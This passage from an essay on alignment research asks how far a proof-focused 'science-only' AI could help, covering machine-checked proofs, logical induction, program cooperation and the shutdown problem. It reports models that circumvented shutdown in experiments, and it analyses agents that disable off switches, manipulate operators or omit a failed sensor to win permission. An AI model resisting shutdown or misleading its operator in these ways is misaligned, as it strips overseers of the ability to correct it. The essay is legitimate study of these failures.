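One commenter had language models compare the formal statement with the intended theorem and look for exploits in the proof. The models reported no problems. Other readers weren't fully reassured. One suggested that a model reading another model's dishonest proof might become dishonest too, and another had seen models add assumptions to make a theorem easier to prove.

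Better evidence came from a contributor who had written his own formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell published anything. He connected Lorell's proof to his version with a little extra code, and Lean accepted it. He also ran the result through a checker that is harder to fool than Lean's usual one, and noted that he no longer had to trust any AI output. Both versions could still contain the same misreading of the conjecture, but that is much less likely when two people work separately.

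Mismatches also appeared in the follow-up work. One contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of variables, with a constant that depends on that number. He had checked the definitions and was satisfied with them, but then noticed that the proof covered only a weaker form of redundancy, in which the latent can be recovered from the remaining variables when any one is left out. He had meant to prove the stronger form, in which any single variable is enough, and later did. When the constant fell to 698, Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the main theorem in the files still had the constant 1771 and that 698 belonged to an intermediate result.

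People can do this checking without understanding the proof. *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026), a paper on chemical reaction networks, comes with about 9,300 lines of Lean, about 7,900 of them adapted from an earlier formalization by OpenAI. The main statement and the definitions behind it take up fewer than sixty lines, not counting Lean's standard mathematical library. A reader who trusts Lean needs to compare only those lines with the theorem in the paper.

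Software may be able to do part of this comparison. Venturim and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches its source, and separately checks by fixed rules whether the proof is complete. On 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three projects, it assigned the right status about 92% of the time with either of two models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 18% of the results it reported as fully formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, none of these reports were wrong, but the tool recognized only about half of the results that were fully formalized. Only seven results were fully formalized, so the percentages are rough, and Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm each result the tool reports as fully formalized.

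A science-only AI could probably help here when the source is precise, since comparing two mathematical statements takes little knowledge of people. It would be less able to notice that a precise statement wasn't what its author cared about. For example, the contributor who proved the wrong form of redundancy had to remember what he wanted in order to notice the mistake.

### How much the missing proof held back

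Wentworth and Lorell said in August 2025 that they had been "bottlenecked pretty hard" on this theorem for three to four months. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". If missing proofs often hold alignment theorists back like this, a science-only prover could speed up their work considerably, even if it never chose a question or proposed a definition.

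Later events make the bottleneck look narrower. Their September 2025 paper uses the deterministic definition, and its translation theorem didn't depend on the conjecture, so the flaw didn't affect it. But they could no longer be sure that ignoring stochastic latents lost no generality. One person who worked on the machine proofs enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the problem was particularly important compared with much else in the wider research programme.

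Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on the missing proof before the first announcement, and Gillen and Harwood worked on it part-time for months afterwards. A capable prover in April 2025 could have saved much of that time and caught the faulty proof before anyone relied on it. But the researchers also wanted to understand natural latents better. They had said that the faulty proof came with new qualitative insights, while the correct one initially came with none that anybody could explain. A shorter proof with a better constant might provide such insights, and one researcher promised to spend as long as it took to understand one.

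The solving step needed no information about people. The formal statement contains only finite probability distributions and a few sums of logarithms, and a prover could learn almost nothing about people from these. But the models that Lorell and the others used were trained on human text, so their success doesn't show that a science-only AI could have found the proof.

People chose the question partly because they wanted to translate between human and AI concepts, and they favoured the deterministic definition because it gave a cleaner account of translation. Neither choice required detailed predictions of human behaviour. But using the result to translate a human concept such as harm would require finding out whether that concept is close to a natural latent over things that people and the AI both observe, which depends on how people use the concept.

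## Logical induction and program cooperation: results that waited for a definition

Wentworth and Lorell had a precise conjecture and needed a proof. In two earlier results associated with MIRI, the definition was arguably the main discovery. One is about how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the other is about how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. If what agent foundations lacks is mostly definitions like these, a science-only AI that excels at proofs may not help it much.

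### Betting on unproved statements

Probability theory handles uncertainty about the world well, but it has trouble with uncertainty about mathematics. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, then every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeyed the rule would therefore have to be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit.

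*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this problem back to at least 1950. According to the paper, a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects 17 of them. For example, a reasoner who can't work out a distant digit of π should give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

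Another item on the list is that nobody should be able to make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against the reasoner. The classical version is too strict, because a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book from any logical fact the reasoner doesn't know. Philosophers had been asking for a weaker version since the 1960s. Garrabrant and colleagues found one that works and made it their definition.

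"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Every day the reasoner posts prices and must buy and sell at them. A slow deductive process also publishes theorems, such as all those with proofs of at most n characters on day n. A trader is any strategy that a program can produce in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

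A trader exploits the market if its net worth can rise without limit but can never fall below some fixed level. Its net worth is calculated under every combination of true and false statements that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From that day on, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth a dollar. Its profit therefore grows forever, so a reasoner with these prices is not a logical inductor.

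It isn't obvious that a logical inductor can exist, because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader makes no profit.

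One surprising consequence of the definition is that a logical inductor can learn a pattern long before the deductive process can confirm each case. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let the nth statement be that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when its input is n. These statements are quick to write down, but proving one means running the program, which may take far longer than n days. Even so, the price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit and repeat this forever, never risking more than a dollar.

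As another example, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. If it stayed near 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and would have to pay out on only about a tenth of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The stronger case for the definition is that they designed the algorithm to have just two of the 17 properties, computability and a precise form of the Dutch book condition, and then proved that ten others follow.

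Given the definition, a prover with no model of humans could in principle have derived those ten. The list came from people's intuitions about good reasoning, but writing it didn't require predicting what a particular person would believe or approve of.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

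Now suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. One early solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but its cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

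*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

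When two FairBots meet, they could both cooperate, but it also seems consistent for both to defect because neither finds a proof. Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles which happens. The theorem applies to formal systems that include arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S. So a system that could prove "if 1 = 2 has a proof, then 1 = 2 is true" could also prove 1 = 2. This is strange, because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove that sentence for any S, even a false one.

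The argument for two FairBots goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second one finds it and cooperates.
2. In the same way, if there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first one cooperates.
3. A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
4. Step 3 follows from the code of the two programs, so the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it.
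5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms are therefore enough to prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The two programs don't have to be identical, so they can be in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. But the outcome depends on what they search for. If a program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same reasoning shows that two copies of it defect.

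FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore defined PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot uses slightly stronger axioms for the second proof, because it would not cooperate with a copy of itself if it used the same axioms for both.

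They then defined a class of such programs, called modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. A mechanical procedure can determine what any two modal agents will do to each other, and two of the researchers wrote software that used it to check the paper's results. Given the definition, finding the outcome of a match requires no insight or knowledge of people.

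A developer might still hesitate to give a science-only AI this kind of problem. The theorem describes how two AI systems that can read each other's code can cooperate without arranging it in advance. Shah wanted to withhold anything that a system could use to plan a betrayal, and the theorem would probably qualify.

### What the theorem leaves open

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose. Its two best-known versions give different answers in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of oneself. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice reveals, so it recommends cooperating, because a player who cooperates has reason to expect the copy to cooperate too. Alternatives to both theories inspired the work on FairBot.

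The result doesn't show which decision theory is right. Someone who accepts causal decision theory can still submit FairBot, because in this game the code does affect the opponent's choice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents a pair of FairBots as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching programs if the other doesn't. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate back, so no opponent can get more than 2 points against it. But a pair of programs that always defect is also a Nash equilibrium, since no opponent can get more than 1 point against either. Players therefore need some further principle to decide which program to submit.

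One candidate is to submit the best program, but "best" is hard to define. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program does best against all opponents. The problem remains even if all the players are modal agents. One modal agent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot sensibly defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot.

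Barasz and colleagues think nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no elegant way to formalize this. They list a natural definition of optimality among their open problems. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Whether the field lacks concepts or proofs

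In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) calls the aim of its research deconfusion, meaning becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can think about clearly using concepts developed since. He argues that researchers are still confused about how to state the alignment problem, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom he quotes, notes that MIRI got very excited about logical induction even though it had "only a moderate amount of math" and no practical engineering.

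Alex Altair (2025) describes the work similarly in *Agent Foundations: Not Really Math, Not Really Science*. He argues that agents are a real phenomenon, but that researchers study them almost entirely with mathematics and still don't know which mathematical objects are the right ones. He finds it hard to see how experiments would help. He compares the work to the theory of computation, where Alan Turing wanted to understand real computing machines, but Altair doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper.

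A commenter on Altair's post disputes this, arguing that very few elegant mathematical ideas turn out to describe anything practical, and that people remember the exceptions. Computation may have been unusually easy to formalize. Humans and current AI models are at least partly agents, so a theory of agency should make testable predictions about them. If it makes none, the commenter sees little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. Another commenter replies that Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing's machines came largely from thought, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The first commenter answers that the successful ideas survived because scientists later checked them against observations.

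If the critic is right, agent foundations needs experiments more than proofs or definitions. Soares had already moved some way in this direction by 2018, when MIRI's new work included building software to test its researchers' intuitions.

Proofs can also test definitions, which is the best reason to think that a fast prover would help a field that lacks concepts. Before logical induction, one group proposed a way, with many attractive properties, to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program could even approximate it. Opponent programs such as TrollBot ruled out simple definitions of the best program in the same way. After Lorell's proof of the natural latents conjecture, a counterexample from a language model quickly ruled out a rival version of the theorem.

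A prover could check whether anything satisfies a new definition, whether something trivial does, and whether the properties researchers want follow from it. If each check took an hour instead of several months, researchers could try many more definitions. None of this requires a model of humans, provided somebody has written down the definition and the properties.

But a proof that a definition fails rarely shows how to fix it. Sawin and Demski also proved that several of the 17 conditions can't all hold together. One is that a reasoner should never become certain of a claim without proof. Another is that a reasoner who checks more and more numbers should become ever more certain of a general claim that is true of every number. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the first condition and gave up the second, but the theorem didn't determine that choice.

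Machine checking can also make a result look more relevant to alignment than it is. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) used Lean to prove the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a result from the 1940s about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Li presents the proof as a rigorous foundation for work in several fields, including AI alignment.

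Li's formal version allows any nonempty finite set of outcomes, and his example is a car, cash and a vacation. One axiom is that the agent can compare any two lotteries, which he admits is an idealization. Another is that preferences never run in a circle. Whether an AI system violates this second axiom can depend on how the outcomes are defined. Suppose the system trades a car for a boat, the boat for a bicycle and the bicycle for the car, and pays a little each time. If the outcomes are just the car, the boat and the bicycle, this appears to violate the axiom. But if "a car after owning a bicycle" is a different outcome from "a car at the start", there is no circle, and the system may satisfy every axiom. Lean can confirm that the theorem holds for either set of outcomes. To apply the theorem to a real AI system, somebody must first decide what the outcomes are and whether the system has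 preferences over them at all, which was already the difficult part for alignment before anybody wrote the Lean proof.

### Whether a machine could propose the definitions

The 2026 evidence on this is thin. In the LessWrong thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, begun in March, a colleague of Lorell's wrote that the two of them tried language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could occasionally finish a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they combined relevant words in ways that made no sense. Asked later about two newer models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, the colleague replied that both were better at what earlier models could already do, but that it was too early to say more. Such models helped with Lorell's proof in August,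 but he and Wentworth had supplied its definitions.

There is better evidence that machines can propose conjectures. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a case in which physicists calculated by hand how small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off each other under special conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their results, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours. But the physicists had chosen the problem and the conditions, a choice that Anthropic treats as the conceptual leap.

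Tests of mathematical ability mostly don't measure this kind of leap. Working mathematicians wrote First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI claimed to have solved six of them, though at least one of its prompts contained a very specific hint. The mathematicians pointed out that most research is working out what the question is, which somebody had already done for all ten problems.

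A machine might be able to choose definitions by a mathematical standard. The prover by Ota and colleagues already selects which of its theorems to keep for later proofs. A similar system could choose definitions that shorten many proofs or lead to many separate results, as the definition of logical induction led to ten. This kind of mathematical taste doesn't obviously require knowing anything about people.

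Some choices that seem to depend on human values can also be expressed in the numbers that describe a problem. Barasz and colleagues expected readers to object that PrudentBot exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally. They replied with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate into something more dangerous but almost certainly won't, so in a sense it cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends. If people cared about viruses as much as about their friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. PrudentBot's definition can therefore stay the same whatever people value, but anyone using it has to know the payoffs.

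A science-only AI would have more trouble with the earlier step of noticing what needs a definition. Altair thinks Archimedes couldn't have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. Altair says he doesn't need to run experiments on agents himself, because decades of ordinary life and many conversations with other researchers have taught him enough about them. Most of the agents he has met are presumably people, and developers of a science-only AI would deliberately withhold that experience. They could give it game-playing programs, bacteria and simulated robots to study instead, which might be enough to suggest concepts such as logical induction, which is about reasoning in general. These examples are less likely to suggest corrigibility, because any definition of it has to describe how an agent treats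 the person trying to correct it.

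## The shutdown problem: theorems about an agent and the person who can stop it

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating anyone. Agents don't have it by default. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if its operator switches it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 8 points. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point but is sure to finish, so it gets 9. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

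*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some theorems about this problem treat the operator as a probability that the button goes down, and others as a person who chooses and sometimes makes mistakes. A prover can handle both as symbols, but a theorem about an operator whom the agent can mislead is harder to state.

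### Paying the agent to shut down

One obvious fix is to give the robot c points when its operator switches it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 8 + 0.2c points. When c is below 5, the robot still does better by disabling the switch. When c is above 11.25, it does better by spending a point to get itself switched off. Wanting to be switched off can be worse, because a robot that can't reach its own switch might do harm on purpose so that people use it. When c is between 5 and 11.25, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone, but this range shrinks as tampering takes fewer points. If tampering takes no points, only c = 10 removes the incentive to tamper.

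Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove general versions of both failures. They then examine utility indifference, a method that adjusts the payment as the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns on humanity. Let N be the agent's normal score and S a score that rewards shutting down properly. After a first action a, the agent receives

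- N, if nobody presses the button,
- S + f(a), if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a], and E stands for the expected value. The correction f(a) makes the agent expect the same total whether or not anyone presses. The robot in the example now expects 10 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent never pays any cost, however small, to change the chance of a press.

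But they also find two serious failures. An agent that writes software for construction machinery won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the shutdown button, because the correction compensates it for any loss it would suffer in a shutdown. The agent also has a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10 points, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 points when the button is pressed. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points instead of 5.

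The programmers appear in this analysis only as the probability that they press the button after each action, so finding the failures took some algebra and no information about people. However, Soares and colleagues narrowed the problem when they formalized it. Their informal description says that a corrigible agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Their five formal conditions are that the agent shuts down after a press, has no incentive to prevent one, has no incentive to cause one, builds only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. None of these conditions forbids deceiving the programmers for purposes unrelated to shutdown. Soares and colleagues also take the score S as given, although they admit that a safe shutdown is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

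### An operator who sometimes makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the operator, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the operator and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the operator always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational operator, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

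They then let the operator make mistakes. She allows an action worth U points with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means she decides more randomly. With β = 5, she is wrong about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake, and about 45% of the time when only 1 is. The table compares the robot above with one that is 95% sure the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for a perfect operator | Waits for an operator with β = 5 |
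|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the operator is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, and a robot that is certain defers only to an operator who is never wrong. This isn't always a flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But people most need to stop a robot that is confident and mistaken. Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful.

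The results depend on what the robot and the operator each know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each observe things that the other can't, and found that giving either one more information can make the robot wait less often.

A prover can treat β as an unknown and derive the value at which the robot stops deferring, but a real operator's β has to come from observing people. The original game also leaves out deception, since the operator's choice depends on what the action is really worth to her and the robot can't change that choice by anything it says.

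### Thornley's theorem and agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley asks which assumptions lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. His first theorem has six, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Five are fairly standard principles of choice, such as that preferences don't run in a circle and that an agent plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

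Thorstad objects to the sixth assumption. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that something may be going badly wrong. Thorstad accepts that agents might be badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but he thinks anyone who relies on that possibility has to argue for it.

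Experiments give some support to his view that requests matter. Thorstad discusses work by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. But these models had learned from human text what a request is. A science-only AI would have much less basis for working out why someone wanted it to stop, so Thornley's sixth assumption may fit it better than it fits a language model.

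Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference that his theorem starts from. Agents would have preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events) of the same length, a condition he calls POST. For example, an agent that collects coins would prefer four coins in five steps to three coins in five steps, but would have no preference between either and one coin in two steps. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between three coins in five steps and one coin in two steps would prefer four coins in five steps to one coin in two steps.

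In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies Neutrality+. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that they hope the agent won't spend resources on making a longer or shorter trajectory more likely. POST is defined only in terms of how long a trajectory is and what happens during it, so the definition doesn't mention the operator.

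In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within each length. Thorstad reports that the agents did both almost perfectly, but he thinks the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or nine if it first presses a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects nine. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages five, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares each game only with the best game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this loss.

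A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* worried that an agent with gaps in its preferences might arbitrarily settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from changing the plan. Someone replied that it was unclear whether this applies to Thornley's proposal.

### A proof that needs an alert operator

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds messages to the off-switch game, so that the AI can tell the operator things before she decides whether to switch it off. The AI gets separate scores for waiting for her decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores' weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety.

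If the task score runs from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. An AI that acts without permission loses 14 points, because its score for waiting drops from +7 to −7. In return it could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, a total of 13. Waiting is therefore best whatever the operator is like. This AI defers because its designers made deference worth more than anything else, not because it expects the operator to know better, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot does.

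Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds, but only for an agent that cares very little about the future. Let γ be the present value of one point in the next round. He states that suitable weights exist when γ is below a limit of at most 1/3, and otherwise relies on capping the rewards. The limit must actually be lower. The theorem requires a safety margin, which is smaller than the fourth weight, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the first four weights. The first three are each larger than the fourth, so the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, and the condition fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more. At γ = 1/9, a point two rounds away counts for about 0.01 points now. A prover could catch this kind of error without a model of humans.

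Nayebi also proves that if someone can tamper with the AI and turn it into an arbitrary program, no algorithm can determine, for every such program and environment, whether the program will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing while P runs and misbehaves if P finishes. An algorithm that could always predict misbehaviour could therefore always predict whether a program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The argument has nothing to do with people, since it would work equally well for an agent that prints the letter q when P finishes. It is still possible to prove that a particular, carefully built agent is safe, and Nayebi shows that checking becomes feasible if the inspector looks only a limited number of steps ahead.

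People matter more in Nayebi's proof that the AI benefits them. A corrigible AI can still do harm if its operator approves everything, so Nayebi adopts a condition called vigilance, which Carey and Everitt (2023) use in *Human Control*. A vigilant operator switches the AI off whenever its action has a lower expected value than shutdown, given what she has observed and what the AI has told her.

Suppose the AI wants permission to run a pump overnight. It could report only that the pump passed yesterday's test, or add that a pressure sensor has failed since then. Both messages are true. Nayebi recognizes that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the score for avoiding irreversible effects to deal with this. But in the last step of his proof, if several true messages have equally little impact, the AI picks the one that leads to the best task score, given how the operator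 is likely to respond. If the two pump messages tie in this way, and the short one gets permission 90% of the time and the full one 20%, an AI whose task score counts only litres pumped will leave out the sensor failure.

This would be harmless if the task score captured everything people wanted, but corrigibility matters because the score might not. A vigilant operator would realize that an AI that says nothing about the sensor may be hiding a fault. The condition therefore requires her to draw the right conclusions even from what the AI leaves out, which excludes the operators an AI could most easily mislead.

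### Defining manipulation without people

Other recent proposals leave manipulation undefined. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, so that it stops as soon as it can escape control. They argue that the risk of it manipulating people into pressing its shutdown button is not so serious. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives an informal theorem about a similar design. The theorem assumes that before developers can build a dangerous AI, they will build a weaker one that can break out of an inner sandbox and press its own shutdown button, which would warn them of the danger. The paper lists "manipulate humans" as a dangerous capability but doesn't define it.

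Soares and colleagues come closer to defining manipulation by describing an action that lowers the agent's normal score and changes the chance of the shutdown button being pressed. This description doesn't refer to psychology, but they call it neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra care to make its successor corrigible, and thereby reassures its programmers, fits the description without manipulating anyone. The description also excludes manipulative lies that don't lower the agent's score.

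A stricter definition of non-manipulation also needs no psychology. Let p be the operator's response rule, which gives the probability that she presses the button after each thing the agent might say or do. An agent is non-manipulative if it would say and do the same things whatever p is. Like the theorem about Maria's approval, this condition covers every possible p, so we can prove that a given program meets it without any information about the operator. The definition rules out the short message about the pump, because the AI chose that message for its effect on her. A science-only AI has little information about p, so it would come close to meeting the definition without any special design. This was the original reason for keeping such a system ignorant of people.

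But this definition excludes too much. An agent that gives a clearer explanation when the operator is confused fails it, and so does Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, which decides whether to wait by considering how reliable the operator is. The definition also permits too much. An agent that always reports only the first page of a log passes, even if the faults are always on the second page. A network also passes if it has fixed habits learned from people's approval, because p shaped those habits during training and no longer affects them. To exclude that network, the definition would have to cover training, and it would then forbid training on approval.

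If the agent is required to leave the operator with accurate beliefs, it has to know what people notice and understand. A complete log of 10,000 pages would give an ideal reasoner accurate beliefs, but a real operator might learn nothing from it. Making sure the operator understands the report isn't always enough to prevent manipulation. An agent might give a short, complete and accurate report, but always ask for permission late on Friday because tired operators agree more often. Whether this is manipulation seems to depend on whether the operator would accept the practice if she knew the reason for it. A formal definition can include a symbol for what she would accept, but somebody then has to say what the symbol stands for.

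An approximate definition of deception may not be good enough. Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing deception gives an agent a reason to search for unusual ways of influencing people that the definition doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to search for them.

### Whether a science-only AI should work on it

That preference is also the best argument for giving the problem to a science-only mathematician. If an agent gains nothing from changing the chance that the button is pressed, it has no reason to bribe, lie or cut wires, and nobody has to list the ways it might interfere. The problem is small and precise, and short calculations have shown that many proposed solutions fail. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. A fast prover could test thousands of ways to combine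 the two scores, or prove that no combination meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions. A solution would matter a great deal because people could then correct other mistakes in an AI, including mistakes about what they value.

However, removing the motive to interfere with shutdown leaves other motives in place. An agent that satisfies POST still prefers nine coins to five in a game of the same length, and POST doesn't rule out deceiving the operator to get the extra coins. Utility indifference also permits manipulation that doesn't lower the agent's utility. An operator who is deceived or manipulated may never learn that she has a reason to press the button, even though the agent would obey at once if she pressed it.

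A science-only AI could do much of the work on making an agent stop when someone presses the shutdown button, provided people define what counts as stopping. It could do much less to ensure that the operator knows when to press the button. That requires defining what it means to inform her fairly, and the definitions proposed without a model of people either forbid useful help or allow her to be misled.

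## Aircraft collision avoidance: what neural network verification can state and prove

The theorems about shutdown concern idealized agents, whereas neural network verification starts from a trained network. It tries to prove that the network meets a specification (a formal statement of what it must or must not do) for every input in a stated set. A long-standing test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its specifications involve only distances, angles, speeds and scores, so a science-only AI could work on them. Alignment researchers also want guarantees about honesty and harm, but nobody knows how to write those as formal specifications.

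### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu originally took its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and there were doubts that the table would fit on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

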